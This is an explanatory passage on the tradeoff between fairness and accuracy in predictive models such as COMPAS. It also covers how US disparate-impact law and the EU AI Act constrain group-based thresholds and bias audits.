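Equalizing error rates often lowers measured accuracy, as it did for the two-score test and the COMPAS models. In *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, Cofone (2025) argues that this tradeoff is not inevitable. A model can accurately predict a recorded outcome that is a poor substitute for what the decision-maker cares about, as with the health program that predicted cost instead of illness. Similarly, an employer who wants good workers might train a model to find applicants who resemble current staff. A fairness adjustment could make the model worse at finding similar people but better at finding good workers. Cofone also points out that several models can be equally accurate but differ in fairness, in which case a developer can choose the fairer one without losing accuracy.

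Equalized odds and equal opportunity require only equal error rates, which can be equally high, as the two-score test showed. This weakens another of Cofone's arguments, that because these criteria refer to error rates, satisfying them cannot conflict with accuracy.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, apply the argument about outcomes to COMPAS. They matched or reweighted defendants so that the Black defendants resembled the others in recorded characteristics such as age and criminal history, then compared risk scores. Black defendants' scores were 12% to 19% higher, depending on the method, and Hispanic defendants' were 5% to 9% higher. They conclude that race causes higher scores and that common prediction models amplify the bias already in the data. Their conclusion assumes that no unrecorded difference between the groups explains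 the higher scores.

They argue that predicting new arrests less accurately is not necessarily a real loss, because arrests reflect policing as well as crime. They also reject the claim that different base rates justify the gap, because they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate.

Their argument shows that a measured loss of accuracy may not be real, but proving that it isn't real is harder. They acknowledge that nobody has reliable data on who commits crimes, so nobody can directly check whether a fairness adjustment makes predictions of crime better or worse. Researchers can only compare the predictions with another imperfect record, such as arrests for violent offences, which also differ by race in Broward County.

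Liang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm Design*, set the problem of labels aside and ask when a given set of inputs forces a trade-off. They imagine finding the best algorithm for each group separately, and compare the two groups' average errors under each:

| | Error in A | Error in B |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced inputs, algorithm best for A | 5% | 15% |
| Balanced inputs, algorithm best for B | 12% | 8% |
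| Skewed inputs, algorithm best for A | 5% | 20% |
| Skewed inputs, algorithm best for B | 6% | 12% |

Inputs are "group-balanced" if each group has a lower error than the other group under its own best algorithm. In an invented example of the balanced case, using the second algorithm for a random 71% of people and the first for the rest would give both groups an error of 10%. The developer has to trade one group's accuracy against the other's, but never has a good reason to make both worse.

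Inputs are "group-skewed" if one group has the higher error even under the algorithm that is best for it. This can happen if medical records are less accurate for poor patients than for rich ones. In the skewed case, no algorithm can lower B's error below 12%. Once B's error reaches 12%, the developer can narrow the gap further only by making predictions worse for A, and perhaps for B too. Liang and colleagues tested two health datasets and found that one was skewed and the other was on the borderline of balance.

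Their result is about a group's average error, which can be low even when its false negative rate is high, as it was for women in the income data.

The two sides are therefore partly describing different situations. Equalizing both error rates generally reduces accuracy if the labels are sound, base rates differ and the scores are already the best that the inputs allow. If the labels are biased or the model is poorly trained, equalizing the error rates may not reduce accuracy in any way that matters.

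### US limits on deciding by group

Even a justified adjustment may be illegal. US law restricts decisions that depend on a person's race or sex, even when they are intended to help a disadvantaged group. When a government takes race into account, courts apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to treat people differently because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and a 1991 amendment bans different cutoff scores for these groups on employment tests. A hiring program with separate thresholds for men and women is therefore almost certainly unlawful, even if the thresholds equalize the FNR. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, which makes separate thresholds for loans very risky.

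Courts have been more willing to accept scores that use sex to improve accuracy. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that in Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women, and its Supreme Court approved this in 2016 because it improved accuracy. The court did not decide whether the practice violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

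The law is less clear about developers who consider group gaps while building a single model for everyone. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better than others. The US Supreme Court ruled that this was illegal discrimination because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable. But the ruling allowed employers to consider how to design a test fairly for everyone before giving it. This suggests that fixing a model before using it is safer than changing its results afterwards.

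The Justice Department now takes a stricter view. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) says that even a racially neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. If courts agreed, an employer choosing between two equally accurate models could be at legal risk merely for picking the one with the smaller racial gap.

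### Disparate impact after the 2025 executive order

US law also restricts neutral practices that have unequal effects, known as disparate impact. Under Title VII, a claim has three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

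The first step usually compares how often each group is selected, not how often the employer misjudges its members. Suppose a hiring test has an FNR and an FPR of 10% for both groups, and 50% of the applicants in A and 20% of those in B are qualified. The test satisfies equalized odds but selects 50% of A and 26% of B. The ratio is 0.52, below the 0.8 that federal guidelines have used as a warning sign since 1978. Error rates matter more in the later steps, as evidence of whether the test works and whether another test would work equally well.

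In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and to begin removing them. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, but several agencies have since changed their rules or proposed to:

- **Credit.** A rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its credit regulations from July 21, 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may not accept the bureau's interpretation. The regulations had included such a test since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.
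- **Housing.** HUD (2026), the federal housing department, proposed in January to remove its own rules and leave the question to the courts. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that housing law does cover disparate impact.
- **Employment.** In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel declared the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) unconstitutional. In its view, only practices with no plausible connection to the job can create liability.

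The June opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out. Former EEOC leaders called the opinion legally flawed and described disparate-impact law as "one of the few legal guardrails" on automated hiring, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). Workers can still sue under Title VII, and states can enforce their own laws.

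A company may still measure its error rates by group under these changes, and it has reason to do so in case it is sued. But it now faces less risk from federal agencies if it doesn't. Measurement can also be difficult because lenders generally may not ask applicants about race or sex, except for mortgages, so they often have to estimate group membership. If a company finds a gap, the legally safest ways to respond are to correct a faulty label or add better inputs for everyone.

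### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes many systems for hiring, credit scoring, policing and medicine as high-risk. Their developers must check training and test data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and must take steps to prevent and reduce those biases. Where appropriate, they must also tell users how well the system performs for particular groups. The Act does not require equal error rates or set a maximum gap, so developers still have to decide which rates to compare and justify that choice.

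To measure a gap in error rates between ethnic groups, a developer needs to know people's ethnicity. EU data protection law treats ethnicity as sensitive data, along with health, religion and sexual orientation, but not age or sex. The AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

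This permission suits an audit better than it suits separate thresholds. An auditor needs ethnicity only for a test set, while ethnic thresholds would require it for every new applicant as long as the system is in use. EU equality law is another obstacle to such thresholds because it generally forbids treating people differently by ethnicity, with narrow exceptions such as measures to compensate for disadvantage. In 2011, the EU's top court also struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums when statistics showed different risks. A neutral rule with unequal effects can still be lawful if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

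The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of the high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. It also proposed that the permission to use sensitive data apply to other AI systems as well. Developers therefore need to check which dates and permissions currently apply.
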